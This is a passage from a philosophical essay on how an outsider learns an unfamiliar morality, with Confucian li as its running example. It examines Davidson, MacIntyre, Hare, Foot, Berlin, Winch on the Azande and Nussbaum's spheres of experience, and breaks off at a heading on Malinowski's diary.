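Under the principle of charity, an interpreter looks at what causes a speaker to accept a sentence, but every belief has many causes. When a man says "mug", the causes include the mug, the light reaching his eyes, and whoever put the mug on the table. Cooper explains that Davidson narrows down the causes through what Davidson calls triangulation, in which two creatures respond to a thing and to each other's responses. For example, a father and his small daughter both turn towards the mug, and each notices the other turning. The mug is the cause they share, rather than anything happening in either's eyes, so the word comes to be about the mug.

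The other person is essential because, if the girl were alone, nothing would distinguish the occasions when she used the word correctly from those when she only thought she had. In the posthumous collection *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) connects this to thought in general, arguing that nobody can have beliefs without the idea that a belief may be mistaken, and that only creatures who communicate with others can have this idea.

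Triangulation helps Quine's linguist by explaining why "Gavagai" is about something in the field and not about patterns of light, but it does not separate the rabbit from the rabbit's parts, which are in the same place. Triangulation also seems to require creatures to sort things in roughly similar ways. If a speaker found one rabbit more like a passing cloud than like another rabbit, the linguist would have no pattern to follow. Cooper notes that Davidson thought small children and at least some animals could triangulate to some degree, so the ability may well start before language.

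The method is harder to apply to moral words. Suppose one child snatches another's toy and a father says "unkind". His daughter can see the snatching, the other child's tears and her father's frown, and any of these could have caused him to say the word. She will need more cases, and probably some explanation, before she knows that he would also call it unkind to mock someone who did not notice.

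### From beliefs to values

Davidson extends charity to values in "Expressing Evaluations" (1984). He argues that an interpreter must work out together what a speaker's words mean, what he believes, and what he wants. He thinks the interpreter should start with wants, because choices reveal beliefs. He imagines a climber who hopes to see into the next valley. One mountain is easy but may not give him the view, while a harder one certainly will. Suppose he values the hard climb halfway between an easy climb with the view and one without it. If he sets off up the easy mountain, he must think he is more likely than not to get the view there.

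That inference requires knowing what the climber thinks he is choosing between, which an interpreter does not know at first. Davidson therefore begins with preferences about sentences. The interpreter finds out which of two sentences a speaker would rather have true, before she knows what either means. From here he uses a theory by Richard Jeffrey, in which nobody cares whether a tautology such as "it will snow or it won't" is true, since it is bound to be. If a tautology has value zero, and the speaker gives a sentence S the probability p, then

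p × value(S) + (1 − p) × value(not-S) = 0.

Davidson's example is someone who wants to be spared a nuclear war tomorrow as much as she wants to find a quarter in the street. If each outcome has value 1 and she thinks peace 99 per cent likely, the formula gives war a value of −99. If she thinks finding a quarter 1 per cent likely, not finding one has a value of about −0.01. An interpreter who observed how much worse she considered war than not finding a quarter could infer how likely she thought each event.

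Before doing this, the interpreter has to recognise negations and tautologies. Davidson shows that a certain pattern of preferences would pick out the connective "not both", from which logicians can define "not", "and" and "or". The interpreter then looks for connections between the speaker's sentences and the world. If the speaker becomes confident of one sentence whenever it rains near him, that sentence probably means that it is raining. Her guess gains support if a sentence about a patter on the roof makes him more confident of the first one. Davidson wants to show that the pattern of a speaker's attitudes contains enough information to interpret him, provided that the pattern is mostly rational. He does not claim that anyone learns a language this way.

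Davidson concludes that the interpreter must match the speaker's values with her own, "in enough to give point to our differences", because the same objects cause desires in both people and she has no other way to tell what the speaker wants. This is convincing in simple cases. For example, if a man runs from a fire and shouts, we assume he dislikes being burned.

It is less clear how much morality the plain cases include. The settler and the Irish farmer both want food, fear violence and resent theft. This is enough for each to understand most of what the other does, but they still disagree about the fence. Charity requires a large overlap in values, but it does not specify which values must be shared or how much weight each should have. An interpreter could satisfy it by assuming shared values about hunger, pain, safety and affection for one's children, without assuming agreement about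 most of *li*.

In "The Objectivity of Values" (1995), Davidson makes the bolder claim that a dispute about values is genuine only if the two sides share criteria that determine who is right. He reasons that we learn when to say "That was wrong" or "How brave" the way we learn to use other words, by noticing what people apply them to. If someone's use differs wildly from ours, we can always decide that he means something else. Davidson concludes that a difference we cannot explain by ignorance or confusion is a sign that we have interpreted someone badly. He expects enlightened people who fully understood one another to agree on their basic values.

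This claim goes further than the argument about interpretation supports. An interpreter who finds that a speaker accepts "A and B" whenever he accepts both A and B has little choice about what his "and" means. She has more choice in interpreting a speaker who ranks loyalty to his parents above his own safety. She can describe that ranking accurately, predict what he will do, and see what he likes about it, without concluding that one of them is confused.

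### A condition on interpretation, not a human faculty

Davidson's requirement of shared beliefs and values would apply to a Saturnian or a talking machine as much as to a human being. He says nothing about a part of the mind that all humans have and other creatures lack. He also warns against announcing "the glorious news that all mankind" shares a single conceptual scheme, because if we cannot make sense of the claim that schemes differ, we cannot make sense of the claim that there is only one.

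Davidson argues that any interpreter must share a great deal with any speaker she understands, but this does not imply a common human morality, a single set of values that everybody shares. Of three travellers, one may speak English and Irish, another Irish and French, and the last French and English. Each pair can talk, but no language is common to all three. The overlap between a Confucian and an Aristotelian might likewise differ from the overlap between a Confucian and a Mohist. Every pair would presumably share a few things, such as elementary logic and beliefs about rain and fire, but these are not moral.

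The condition also doesn't explain how a learner succeeds. It implies that a student of *li* who understands her teachers agrees with them about a lot, but it doesn't identify the ability that lets her find that agreement. In *Stout on Relativism, Liberalism, and Communitarianism*, Michael Quirk makes a related objection, that Davidson treats understanding as matching beliefs, when beliefs make sense only against a background of habits and skills. He draws on Hubert Dreyfus, for whom people who come to understand another culture share its "know-how and discriminations", which they pick up through long everyday contact. The objection is fair as a point about learning, since a student may assent to every sentence in the *Analects* about bowing and still not see that a particular bow was perfunctory. It is weaker against Davidson's main argument, because he could reply that people who share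 skills will also share many beliefs about hosts, steps and bows.

### Haldane's dilemma for MacIntyre

John Haldane, who is sympathetic to MacIntyre's revival of Aquinas, used Davidson's argument against MacIntyre. As Cooper presents the objection, MacIntyre uses language to tell cultures apart, so that a culture is distinct from ours to the extent that we have to learn its words as terms in a second language. Haldane replies that either those words concern recognisably the same things as ours, so we can match them up, or we cannot match them with anything, so we have no ground for calling them meaningful. He adds that MacIntyre writes informatively, in English, about cultures he describes as closed to English.

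MacIntyre replies that each language has its own standards of good translation. Cooper objects that the two languages must share some standards, such as basic consistency, or neither side could recognise the other's as standards. Haldane can then ask the same question about the standards.

Cooper's own solution relies on his reading of MacIntyre, in which foreign moral words are untranslatable only at a certain stage of enquiry. Speakers also have a motive to get past that stage, because people who believe their tradition is true and meet a rival that seems incompatible with it cannot defend their belief until they can express the rival's claims. On this reading, MacIntyre can accept that we could eventually translate any foreign moral word while denying that we can always do so today.

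A learner may have good evidence that *li* is meaningful before she can say in English what it means, since her teachers use it consistently, correct one another and give reasons. This case lies between Haldane's two options, which removes most of the dilemma. Davidson allows for it, since he accepts that translation can fail locally when it mostly succeeds, and he explicitly sets aside cases in which one language can express what another cannot. MacIntyre's examples are nearly all of that kind. Cooper also points out that in a later paper Davidson describes linguistic competence as skill in adjusting to other speakers as they talk, which is close to MacIntyre's "going on and going further".

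The two philosophers seem to differ more about error. MacIntyre says that a whole scheme might be false, whereas Davidson holds that most of anyone's beliefs must be true. Cooper argues that this difference, too, is smaller than it seems, because MacIntyre thinks people can seriously doubt their whole scheme only when a rival challenges it, and they can recognise a rival only if they already share a good deal with it.

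Davidson and MacIntyre still disagree about whether understanding brings common standards with it. Davidson uses "incommensurable" to mean "not intertranslatable", and his 1974 argument is directed at incommensurability in that sense. MacIntyre also uses the word for disputes that no shared standard could settle, and his bilingual understands both sides of the quarrel over the fence but cannot settle it. According to "The Objectivity of Values", that quarrel is genuine only if shared criteria determine an answer. MacIntyre's description seems more accurate here. Both parties know that they are talking about the same fence and the same field, and that one wants the fence gone and the other wants it to stay. It would be strange to call their dispute merely verbal because they have no agreed test for ownership. Davidson concedes that some very difficult or unusual moral problems may have no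 clear answer, but he does not say that such a problem could divide whole communities.

### What makes a foreign word a moral word

Davidson closes that essay with a real missionary, Thomas Bridges, who worked in Patagonia in the 1880s. Darwin had taken the local people's speech for little more than grunts, but Bridges found a rich vocabulary. Davidson quotes the travel writer Bruce Chatwin, who says that outsiders found few words for moral ideas in such languages and assumed that the ideas were missing too. To avoid this mistake, a missionary needs some way to recognise moral words.

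In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the British philosopher R. M. Hare imagines a missionary who lands among cannibals with a grammar book that gives him their word for "good". He applies the word to people who are meek and gentle, while the cannibals apply it to people who are bold and collect more scalps than average. Hare argues that they can still understand each other, since both use the word to commend, and that they disagree about whom to commend. If the word meant "collects many scalps", the missionary would just be misdescribing a gentle man when he called him good.

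Hare separates the meaning of a word like "good" from the criteria for applying it. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3.3, "Ideals"*, a summary of a book by Hare's son, illustrates this with knives. Sharpness is a criterion for calling a knife good, but someone who sincerely calls it good also endorses the principle that knives should be judged that way. Someone who makes a moral judgment about action commits himself to an imperative to act. On this view, a learner needs very little in common with the people she studies. She has to recognise when they are commending something, but their criteria for commending it could be anything.

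Commending is harder to spot than this suggests because, as Davidson observes, people commend things with all sorts of words. A farmer who says "This pig is fat" may be trying to sell it, and a guest who calls the Camembert ripe is probably praising it, but neither "fat" nor "ripe" means "good". Hare could reply that the missionary should listen for longer, since people also say "fat" when they are not praising anything. That would help him find the general word for "good", but not a specifically moral word, because people call knives good too. *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists* discusses this difficulty for philosophers who explain moral judgments by the attitudes they express. Someone can be against a sports team without disagreeing with a person who thinks the team is morally beyond reproach, so these philosophers have to specify which attitude is the moral one.

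Philippa Foot, another British philosopher, argued in the late 1950s that attitude is never enough to make a view moral, because only some kinds of content can be moral. Suppose a man says a good person is one who clasps and unclasps his hands, and offers no further explanation. However warmly he commends hand-clasping, we would not know what he was talking about, so we could not understand him as having even an eccentric morality. Foot thought that moral virtues must have some connection with human good and harm, and that people cannot decide for themselves what counts as harm.

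*Li* is a good test of this, because bowing at the foot of some steps looks almost as arbitrary as clasping one's hands. A visitor who knew only that Confucians commended it might reasonably take it for a superstition or a game. She begins to see it as part of a morality when she hears that bowing at the top is arrogant, because she knows what arrogance does to other people. Similarly, if bold men protect the cannibals' village from raiders, the missionary can see why people admire them, even if he is horrified that they prove their boldness by taking scalps. In both cases the learner relies on knowledge of what helps and hurts people, which is much more than Hare's missionary was supposed to need.

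David Cooper drew on Davidson to reach a similar view, that moral beliefs must concern such things as welfare and suffering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he reasoned that we can identify a belief as moral only if there is massive agreement about its subject. Michele Moody-Adams used the same kind of argument to conclude that fundamental moral disagreement is impossible. Her conclusion does not follow, because two people may agree that morality is about welfare and suffering but disagree about whose suffering counts or whether honour is worth dying for. The boundary of morality is also unclear. Midgley, in *Is 'Moral' a Dirty Word?*, compares "moral" to a small carpet that people keep tugging about to cover a room that has grown too big for it. Some rules of *li* about dress may fall outside what English speakers call "moral", even if the translation is correct.

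Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons's Moral Twin Earth thought experiment is aimed at philosophers who think that moral words refer to natural properties, and that a community's use of the words helps determine which ones. On the twin planet, people use "right" and "good" much as we do, to reason about well-being and decide how to act. But our moral theory is concerned mainly with consequences, and theirs mainly with duties. If "obligatory" therefore refers to different properties on the two planets, a visitor who says that giving to charity is obligatory and a local who denies it could both be correct, and they would be talking past each other. Horgan and Timmons think the two obviously disagree, so the words must mean the same on both planets. Elliott and Isserow reply in *Moral Kombat* that people can disagree without meaning the same thing by their words, because disagreement depends on the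 speakers' attitudes and not on the propositions they express. This seems right, and it means that a learner can have a real moral dispute with the other side before she can translate their words exactly. Elliott and Isserow also imagine people who call an action "right" only if it involves hard cardiovascular exercise, and "permissible" only if it involves going to the gym. Most of us would conclude that they were talking about fitness. Horgan and Timmons stipulated that their twins reason about well-being, so our sense that we would be arguing with them about morality depends on Foot's condition as well as Hare's.

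## Berlin, Winch and Nussbaum on a common human life

If Foot was right that we recognise a morality by its connection with human good and harm, an outsider must know a good deal about what helps and hurts people before she can learn an unfamiliar one. A natural explanation is that she knows this because she is human too. Isaiah Berlin, Peter Winch and Martha Nussbaum each defended a version of this idea.

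All three appeal to a shared humanity, but Berlin relies mainly on the learner's imagination, whereas Winch and Nussbaum rely on circumstances the learner shares with the people she wants to understand. If nobody could feel their way into a stranger's mind, much of what Berlin says would be wrong, but Nussbaum's account would be almost unaffected.

### Entering another outlook

Berlin's view owes much to two eighteenth-century writers, Giambattista Vico and Johann Gottfried Herder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, the philosopher R. G. Collingwood introduced him to both at Oxford. Vico argued that people can understand laws, myths and languages in a way they can never understand stars or stones, because people made them. He used the Italian verb *entrare*, "to enter", for a historian's effort to grasp the outlook of a people long dead. On Berlin's reading,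 Vico thought that only a harsh society, with ambitious and cruel masters, could have produced Homer's poems. To understand why Achilles would rather see his own side lose than accept an insult, a modern reader has to work out what honour meant to such men, but she does not have to wish she had lived among them.

Herder, a German pastor and philosopher of the next generation, compared the cultures of many peoples and held that each had its own centre of gravity. He warned readers not to judge Scandinavian sagas or the poetry of the Bible by the rules of Parisian critics. Comparing cultures helps a learner in a different way from Vico's method of entering into them. It can show her that a rule of taste she thought universal is only French, but it doesn't tell her how the saga's first listeners felt.

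Berlin drew on these two to develop the view that we study nature from outside and culture from within, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains. A physicist should take as little as possible for granted, but a historian has to begin from her own experience of having motives and feelings, and from common-sense assumptions about how people behave. She can correct these assumptions when they fit badly with what she finds, but she can't give all of them up.

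In "The Pursuit of the Ideal" (1988), Berlin argues that cultures can communicate across time and space only because "what makes men human is common to them". If we shared no values with remote peoples, he says, each civilisation would sit in its own sealed bubble and we could not understand the others at all. But we partly understand them when we read Plato or the novels of medieval Japan.

This argument shows only that a reader shares some values with Plato and some with the Japanese novelist Murasaki Shikibu. These need not be the same values, just as three travellers can talk in pairs without a language common to all three. Berlin believed something stronger. In a passage quoted in Shunya's Notes' *Berlin on Pluralism* (2007), he says that the number of values a person can pursue while remaining recognisably human is finite, "let us say 74, or perhaps 122, or 26". If another man pursues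 one of these values and Berlin does not, Berlin can still see what it would be like to be drawn to it in that man's circumstances.

Berlin's numbers are obviously a joke, and it matters little whether the number of values is finite. There are finitely many Chinese characters, and plenty of people cannot read any of them. His more important claim is that any human being could come to feel the attraction of each value. Berlin needs this claim to explain how a pacifist can understand Achilles, but he does not think it commits the pacifist to approving of him. In the same passage, he rejects the view that choosing between kindness and concentration camps is a matter of taste, like taking milk in coffee.

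### People who worship wood

Berlin tests the limits of his view with an imaginary people who worship trees. He could understand them if they believed that trees symbolized fertility, that trees had mysterious powers, or that the grove was sacred to Athena. But these people worship trees only because trees are wood. When he asks why they worship wood, they reply only that it is wood. Berlin says that he does not know what they mean, that there is a real barrier between him and them, and that they are "not human for me".

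One could reply that Berlin gives up too early. Everyone eventually runs out of reasons. A mother asked why she minds that her son is in pain may say "because he's in pain" and be unable to add anything. We still understand her, because we know how that answer fits with the rest of her life. A visitor who stayed with the wood-worshippers could find out whether they burn wood in winter, whether they apologise to a door after slamming it, and who mourns when a tree comes down. She may also have misunderstood their word for wood. The Chinese word for wood, *mu*, is also the name of one of the five phases of traditional cosmology, which links it with spring and growth, so a man whose only reason was "because it is *mu*" might mean a great deal by it. On this view, a more patient visitor would understand more than Berlin was able to imagine.

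Berlin could answer that each of these discoveries would give the people a further reason, and he has stipulated that they have none. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe discusses a similar case in *Intention* (1957). A man says he wants a saucer of mud. We ask what is desirable about it, whether he likes the smell or wants to show that he owns something, but he says no to everything and insists he just wants it. Anscombe thinks we can then make no sense of his claim to want it. If the wood-worshippers are like this man, there is nothing for anyone to imagine, and the example does show a limit of understanding.

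However, the example shows a real barrier only by stipulation. A real traveller never learns that a people has no further reason, only that she hasn't found one yet. Darwin heard little more than grunts in the speech of Tierra del Fuego, which Bridges later found so rich, and he would have had as much excuse as Berlin for saying that he had met a real barrier. So the example illustrates what a wholly unintelligible value would be like, but it gives no way to recognise one.

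Vico had already distinguished the limits of imagination from the limits of understanding. He wrote in the *New Science* that we cannot imagine at all how the earliest human beings thought, and can understand them only with great effort. If he is right, we can sometimes understand what we cannot imagine. A scholar might be able to explain what a sacrifice meant to the people who made it, and predict when they would make another, without any sense of what it felt like. Berlin tends to treat the two limits as one, since he tests whether he understands a way of life by asking whether he can conceive of living it. Clifford Geertz, who attacked the idea that anthropologists work by empathy, would have rejected this test.

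Berlin's remark that the wood-worshippers are "not human for me" also creates a problem for his explanation. If he counts as human only the people he can understand, then it is true by definition that he can understand all humans, and their common humanity cannot explain why he understands them. He needs some other way to identify human beings. The obvious one, and the one Winch and Nussbaum start from, is that they are born, grow up needing other people, get hungry and die.

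### Winch on the Azande

Winch was a British philosopher influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. His essay "Understanding a Primitive Society" (1964) is mainly about the Azande of central Africa. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard had lived among them and described their beliefs in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937).

Evans-Pritchard found that the Azande blamed witches for most misfortunes. In one of his examples, an old granary collapses on people sitting in its shade. The Azande know that termites have eaten the supports and that people sit there to keep out of the sun. They want to know why it fell when these particular people were underneath, and their answer is witchcraft. To find out who is responsible, they consult an oracle by giving poison to a fowl, asking the poison a question, and seeing whether the bird dies.

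Lukes, in *Synopsis of Winch*, quotes Evans-Pritchard calling Zande ideas about witchcraft "eminently coherent". But Evans-Pritchard also thought that they were false, and that there obviously are no witches. *Evans-Pritchard's mistake* (2014) argues that Winch objects to the standard Evans-Pritchard used, not simply to his disagreement with the Azande. Evans-Pritchard asked whether Zande beliefs agree with reality as science describes it. Winch replies that the Azande are not using their ideas about witchcraft to explain the world as a scientist would, so it is a mistake to judge those ideas as a failed theory.

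Winch's favourite evidence is a contradiction that does not bother the Azande. They believe witchcraft is a substance in the body that a man inherits from his father and a woman from her mother. If they find it in one dead man, it seems to follow that all the men of his clan are witches, and if they fail to find it, that none are. Evans-Pritchard reports that the Azande can see the argument but do not draw the conclusion, because they are interested only in whether a particular man is bewitching someone at a particular time. Winch says a European who presses them to draw it has misunderstood what they are doing. This is partly persuasive, because English people who cross their fingers for luck in an exam would also be baffled by a visitor who asked how that affects the result.

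The essay's other target was the young MacIntyre, whose position was then nearly the opposite of the one he later took in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* In 1962 he had written that, to explain why some societies take certain criteria to be rational, we should begin from the fact that the criteria are rational. Winch replied, in a passage Lukes quotes, that standards of rationality in different societies do not always coincide. He still accepts that people's ideas must be open to checking against something independent of them, and that any form of rationality we can grasp must meet some demand for consistency. But he thinks we can find out what counts as consistent in a practice only by looking at the life around it.

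MacIntyre had also discussed an Aboriginal Australian practice in which a man carries a stick or stone and treats it as his soul. If he loses it, he anoints himself as his people anoint the dead. MacIntyre found the idea incoherent. Winch compares the man to a lover who carries a lock of his beloved's hair. If the lover loses it, he may feel that he has betrayed her and ask her to forgive him. Husbands and wives can feel much the same about a lost wedding ring. Nobody thinks that these people are mistaken about what hair and rings can do. A learner might proceed as Winch does, by remembering something that has a similar place in her own life and then looking for the differences, rather than by consulting a list of human universals.

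Winch treats Zande crop rites in the same spirit. A farmer may perform them because the harvest matters greatly to him and he cannot control it. In Winch's words, the rites can "express an attitude to contingencies". Accusations of witchcraft, too, belong to a drama of resentment, revenge and expiation that lets neighbours go on living together after something terrible has happened. Lerner (2006), in *Understanding A (Secular) Primitive Society*, considers this idea of dealing with misfortune fundamental for Winch. Lagerspetz and Ahlskog similarly say in *Sixty-Five Years of an Idea* that belief in witchcraft is one of many human ways of coping with conflict and chance, not a primitive substitute for science.

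Winch probably goes too far here. The Azande consulted the oracle before a journey to find out whether the journey was safe, and they checked the answer by putting the question the other way round to a second fowl. People who only wished to express an attitude would hardly need to check. Lagerspetz and Ahlskog also say that understanding must begin from how the people involved understand themselves, and a Zande farmer would presumably say that his medicines make things grow. Winch can still be right that a visitor who sees only bad technology has missed most of what the practice does, since a rite meant to help the crops may also help a man bear losing them.

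Evans-Pritchard himself kept a supply of the poison in his house. He ran his household by the oracle's verdicts and remarked that this worked as well as any other method he knew. He learned when to ask, how to word a question and what to do with the answer, but he still thought there were no witches. This is a fairly clear case of someone learning a practice well without accepting the beliefs behind it.

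### Birth, death and sexual relations

If we may not judge Zande magic by the standards of science, we need some other way to see its point. Winch says that we must extend our own idea of what makes sense until it has room for that of the Azande. Lukes notes that Winch only hints at how. At the end of his essay, Winch suggests that understanding a society's rules means seeing how they make sense of human life, and that any idea of a human life involves the "limiting notions" of birth, death and sexual relations. He quotes Vico's observation that all nations, however remote from each other, have some religion, hold solemn marriages and bury their dead.

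People everywhere are born, have sex and die. According to *The Good and Bad in Sexual Relations*, Winch regards these three as more than events or experiences within a life, because they shape what people can make of human life and morality and determine the "ethical space" in which good and evil are possible. A person does not live through her own death as she lives through an illness, but the fact that she will die affects what she can put off, what she can promise, and whether it matters that she wasted ten years. A student of *li* can draw on this to see that Zhou funerals concern what the living owe the dead, because she faces that question too.

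Wittgenstein had made a related remark in section 206 of the *Philosophical Investigations*. He imagines an explorer in a country with a wholly strange language, and asks when the explorer would say that the people were giving orders, obeying them or rebelling against them. He answers that we interpret an unknown language by reference to "the common behaviour of mankind". In *Philosophical Investigations 206*, Raatzsch sets out three readings of "common". Eike von Savigny takes it to mean regular within the group the explorer is watching. Joachim Schulte thinks the explorer must share the behaviour too. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker think the behaviour belongs to all human beings, and includes the way people are struck by birth, death and procreation, by the sun and moon and by the seasons.

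Baker and Hacker's reading brings Wittgenstein very close to Winch, but Savigny points out that they support it with manuscripts and not with the text around section 206. In any case, an explorer needs only the middle reading. If the people she is watching behaved regularly but quite unlike her, she could correlate their sounds and movements but would have no reason to call any of them an order. If she and they share enough, it does not matter to her whether the rest of humanity shares it. The universal reading becomes plausible because mortality is common to every pair of cultures, whereas with most values, what an outsider shares with a people may differ from case to case.

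Even a fully shared way of life may not be enough for understanding. In section 207, Wittgenstein imagines people who carry on the usual human activities and make sounds that seem like speech. Their work falls into confusion if someone gags one of them, so the sounds affect what they do. But there is no regular connection between the sounds and their actions, and the explorer cannot learn their language because they don't have one. Hopkins takes the two sections together to mean that understanding requires both the usual human activities and a regular connection between those activities and what people say.

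Raatzsch adds that Wittgenstein distinguishes an explorer who watches from one who tries to learn. In section 200, two people from a tribe without games sit at a board and go through the moves of chess. An observer would say they were playing. Raatzsch asks what would happen if we sat down to play against one of them. This supports MacIntyre's point that an outsider has to join in, and it is also a reason for caution about shared circumstances. A visitor who sees people weeping round a body will think she recognises mourning. She may be right, but she will know more after she has taken part in a funeral and someone has corrected her for weeping at the wrong time.

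Winch's three notions do not fit his own main example very well. Zande witchcraft is about sick children, failed hunts and collapsing granaries. Death comes into it, but sexual relations and birth have no special place. Illness, hunger and bad luck seem just as good starting points for an outsider, and Winch gives no clear reason for leaving them out.

### Nussbaum's spheres of experience

Nussbaum's list is longer, and in *Non-Relative Virtues* (1987) she takes a procedure for using it from Aristotle. She is writing against admirers of Aristotle such as MacIntyre, Foot and Bernard Williams, who she thinks had all linked an ethics of virtue with some form of relativism because lists of virtues differ so much from place to place. Aristotle's own list includes a "greatness of soul" that sounds like the manner of a Greek gentleman. Nussbaum replies that Aristotle begins each discussion with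 an area of life in which nearly everyone has to act somehow, and asks what it would be to act well there. He does not start from the names of virtues that Greeks admired, and he even says that several of his virtues have no name.

For courage, the area, or sphere, is fear of serious harm and especially of death. The thin definition of courage is whatever it is to have a settled disposition to act well when facing such fear. This leaves open what a courageous person does, and different societies, or one society at different times, fill it in differently. According to Aristotle, Greeks once thought that courage was waving swords about, and later came to a more inward and civic idea of it. These are rival accounts of one thing, so the people who hold them can argue. Nussbaum hopes that argument will eventually produce a full, or thick, definition.

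Nussbaum's model is the word "thunder". People heard a noise in the clouds and named it before anyone knew what it was. One person said Zeus was making it and another gave a physical explanation, but they disagreed about the same noise. In the same way, shared experience settles what "courage" refers to before anyone agrees what courage is. The question arises in every culture, because everyone who fears death responds to that fear, well or badly.

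Several of the rival answers in Nussbaum's paper come from within Greece or from its later readers:

| Sphere of experience | Aristotle's virtue | A rival answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of serious harm, especially death | Courage | Waving swords about |
| Bodily appetites | Moderation | Plato's asceticism |
| Slights and injuries | Mildness of temper | The quick anger that Greeks expected of men |
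| One's own worth | Greatness of soul | Christian humility |

The last row is useful for *li*. Confucius refuses to bow at the top of the steps because he considers it arrogant, and a visitor from anywhere will have met the question of how much a person should make of himself. She can place the bow in this sphere without knowing any Chinese word for it. She still wouldn't know when to bow, but she would have a better start than Hare's missionary, who could only tell that the cannibals were commending something.

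It also explains what Nussbaum found missing in MacIntyre. In her 1989 New York Review of Books piece on *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?*, she accuses him of arguing in a circle and complains that he is silent about the problems that human beings share wherever they live, and about shared capacities such as humour, friendship, love, logic and the thirst for understanding. She points out that modern readers can understand a Homeric hero's fear of death. Her complaint about his silence was fair in 1989, but MacIntyre answered at least part of it ten years later in *Dependent Rational Animals*.

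Nussbaum considers the objection that thunder is a bad model for the virtues. People hear thunder itself, but they experience courage only through the fear it responds to, and one problem may have several good solutions. She largely accepts this. She thinks debate will rule out some accounts but may leave a few, and that English and Athenian friends can keep different customs about visiting without either being wrong. The objection hardly matters to someone who wants to *learn* a morality, because they need to know which problem a practice responds to and can decide later whether it is the only right response.

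### When fear and appetite differ too

Nussbaum says the really serious threat to her position is the objection that the experiences themselves vary. People learn what to fear and how to fear it, and they have believed very different things about death. A man who expects to join his ancestors when he dies and a man who expects nothing may not fear the same thing. Appetites vary as well. The Epicureans argued that people who hear often enough that a good meal needs meat will come to crave meat. The French historian Michel Foucault found that the Greeks worried about mastering their appetite for sex much as they did their appetite for food and drink, and did not think it very important whether a man desired men or women. Nussbaum concludes that in a real sense nobody in such a culture had the "homosexual experience" that modern people argue about.

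The Stoics thought that even our judgment of pain is learned. In their account, a newborn baby cries, adults assume it is suffering and rush to comfort it, and the baby learns from their reaction that pain is bad. If the Stoics were right, Winch's limits and Nussbaum's spheres would have no foundation left.

A defender could limit the claim to what is clearly the same everywhere, such as the fact that human bodies stop working. But a learner may be unable to infer anything from so little. Herodotus relates that the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers, and they said no sum would be enough. He then asked some Callatiae, an Indian people who did eat their dead fathers, what they would take to burn them, and they cried out in horror. Both peoples know that fathers die, but that fact alone would not allow either to guess what the other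 does with the dead, or why.

In her reply, Nussbaum gives up the idea of a neutral foundation. She agrees that there is no "innocent eye", and that culture shapes even what people see and hear. But she thinks relativists underestimate how far experiences overlap. Sophocles' *Antigone*, in which a young woman dies for burying her brother, still moves us, though we find much of it strange. People from different countries who discuss hunger talk about the same problem, unless one of them is committed to a theory on which this is impossible. Nussbaum lists eight areas where the overlap is large: mortality, the body, pleasure and pain, the wish to understand, planning one's life, early infancy, fellowship with others, and humour. She sees these as "nuclei of experience" around which societies build in different ways.

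Nussbaum's evidence is uneven. She is surely right that the Stoic story about babies is implausible, and that a baby's recoil from pain comes before any teaching. She is also right that Africans and Asians digest their food in the same way as Europeans, but this shows only that everybody needs to eat, which doesn't help an outsider understand a fast. The *Antigone* example proves less than she suggests, because a play can move people who misunderstand it, and Sophocles cannot correct them. She also mentions a conversation in which an anthropologist described an event that seemed bizarre to Westerners, and the psychoanalyst Melanie Klein explained it as a universal pattern of mourning. The anthropologist accepted the explanation, but Nussbaum does not report what the mourners thought of it.

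The reply works best if the common part only has to let the learner recognise what a practice is about, not explain its full meaning. In Darius's experiment, each side was horrified because it took the other's custom for an insult to the dead, so both already understood that the customs were ways of treating the dead. A Greek who grasped that the Callatiae were trying to honour their fathers would still have to find out why eating them was an honour, and only the Callatiae could tell him. But he would know what to ask, whereas Berlin did not know what to ask the wood-worshippers.

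Deciding which sphere a practice belongs to is a harder problem. A visitor using Nussbaum's list might put Cengzi's lifelong care to keep his body whole under the fear of harm, and wonder whether he had been a coward. His students would have put it under what we owe our parents. Nussbaum admits that Aristotle's labels sometimes settle a question in advance, as "mildness of temper" does against anyone who admires anger. Labels for the spheres can do the same. Two of Aristotle's spheres concern managing one's own property, and Nussbaum concedes that these may not be universal, since people could live without private property. The Irish complaint about the fence was that nobody could own the field. A settler who filed the quarrel under property would have taken his own side before hearing the other. He would do better to file it under the distribution of limited resources, which both communities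 had to deal with, but he would need to listen to the Irish to find that out.

### Shared interests without a special capacity

Nussbaum mentions a remark of Aristotle's that helps show how much shared interests can do by themselves. Aristotle says that neither animals nor gods have concepts such as just and unjust. Animals cannot form them, and gods could but would have no use for them, because they never run short of anything and never die.

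Shared circumstances are not enough for learning a moral tradition. A dog in a Zande village is born, mates, goes hungry and will die, but though it lives beside the oracle all its life, it never learns what a question to the oracle is. A human learner shares these needs, but she can also learn a language, follow a reason, and notice that somebody is frightened or that a mourner isn't really grieving. None of these abilities is specifically moral, since she also uses all of them when she learns to play cards.

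The kind of imagination Berlin describes helps, but people can often manage with less of it than he suggests. Someone who is bad at guessing what others feel can ask them, and he can understand why the answer matters because he has felt fear himself. Winch came to think that something more basic than imagination is involved. In a paper from 1987, he takes up Wittgenstein's idea that "primitive reactions" are crucial to how moral concepts form (Winch, 2021, *Unity*). Flinching at another person's injury would be an example. Winch also answers the objection that such reactions can be immoral as easily as moral. The objection has some weight, because people also gloat without being taught to. If both reactions are natural, having them may help a learner recognise pity and spite in others, but she cannot learn from them which of the two a tradition admires.

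The gods show what shared interests add. Suppose that an immortal, who cannot be hurt and has an excellent memory, wants to learn the word "brave". It could watch soldiers and surgical patients and learn to apply the word to them, much as a colour-blind person learns that ripe tomatoes are red. But it would go wrong when a case looked different from the ones it had seen. Suppose a woman puts down a letter from the hospital, picks it up again and opens it, and her sister says that was brave. The immortal has seen thousands of people open letters and would not see why this was different. Someone from the other side of the world who has never had a letter from a hospital, but knows that she herself will die, would understand as soon as she heard what the letter might say.

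## Geertz, Gadamer, Taylor and Stout on understanding without a common foundation

The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz thought that an outsider can come to understand a people without sharing their feelings or even liking them very much. Gadamer, Taylor and Stout describe this process differently, but they agree with him that it happens piece by piece, through comparison and correction. None of them attributes its success to a special faculty that all human beings have.

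### Malinowski's diary

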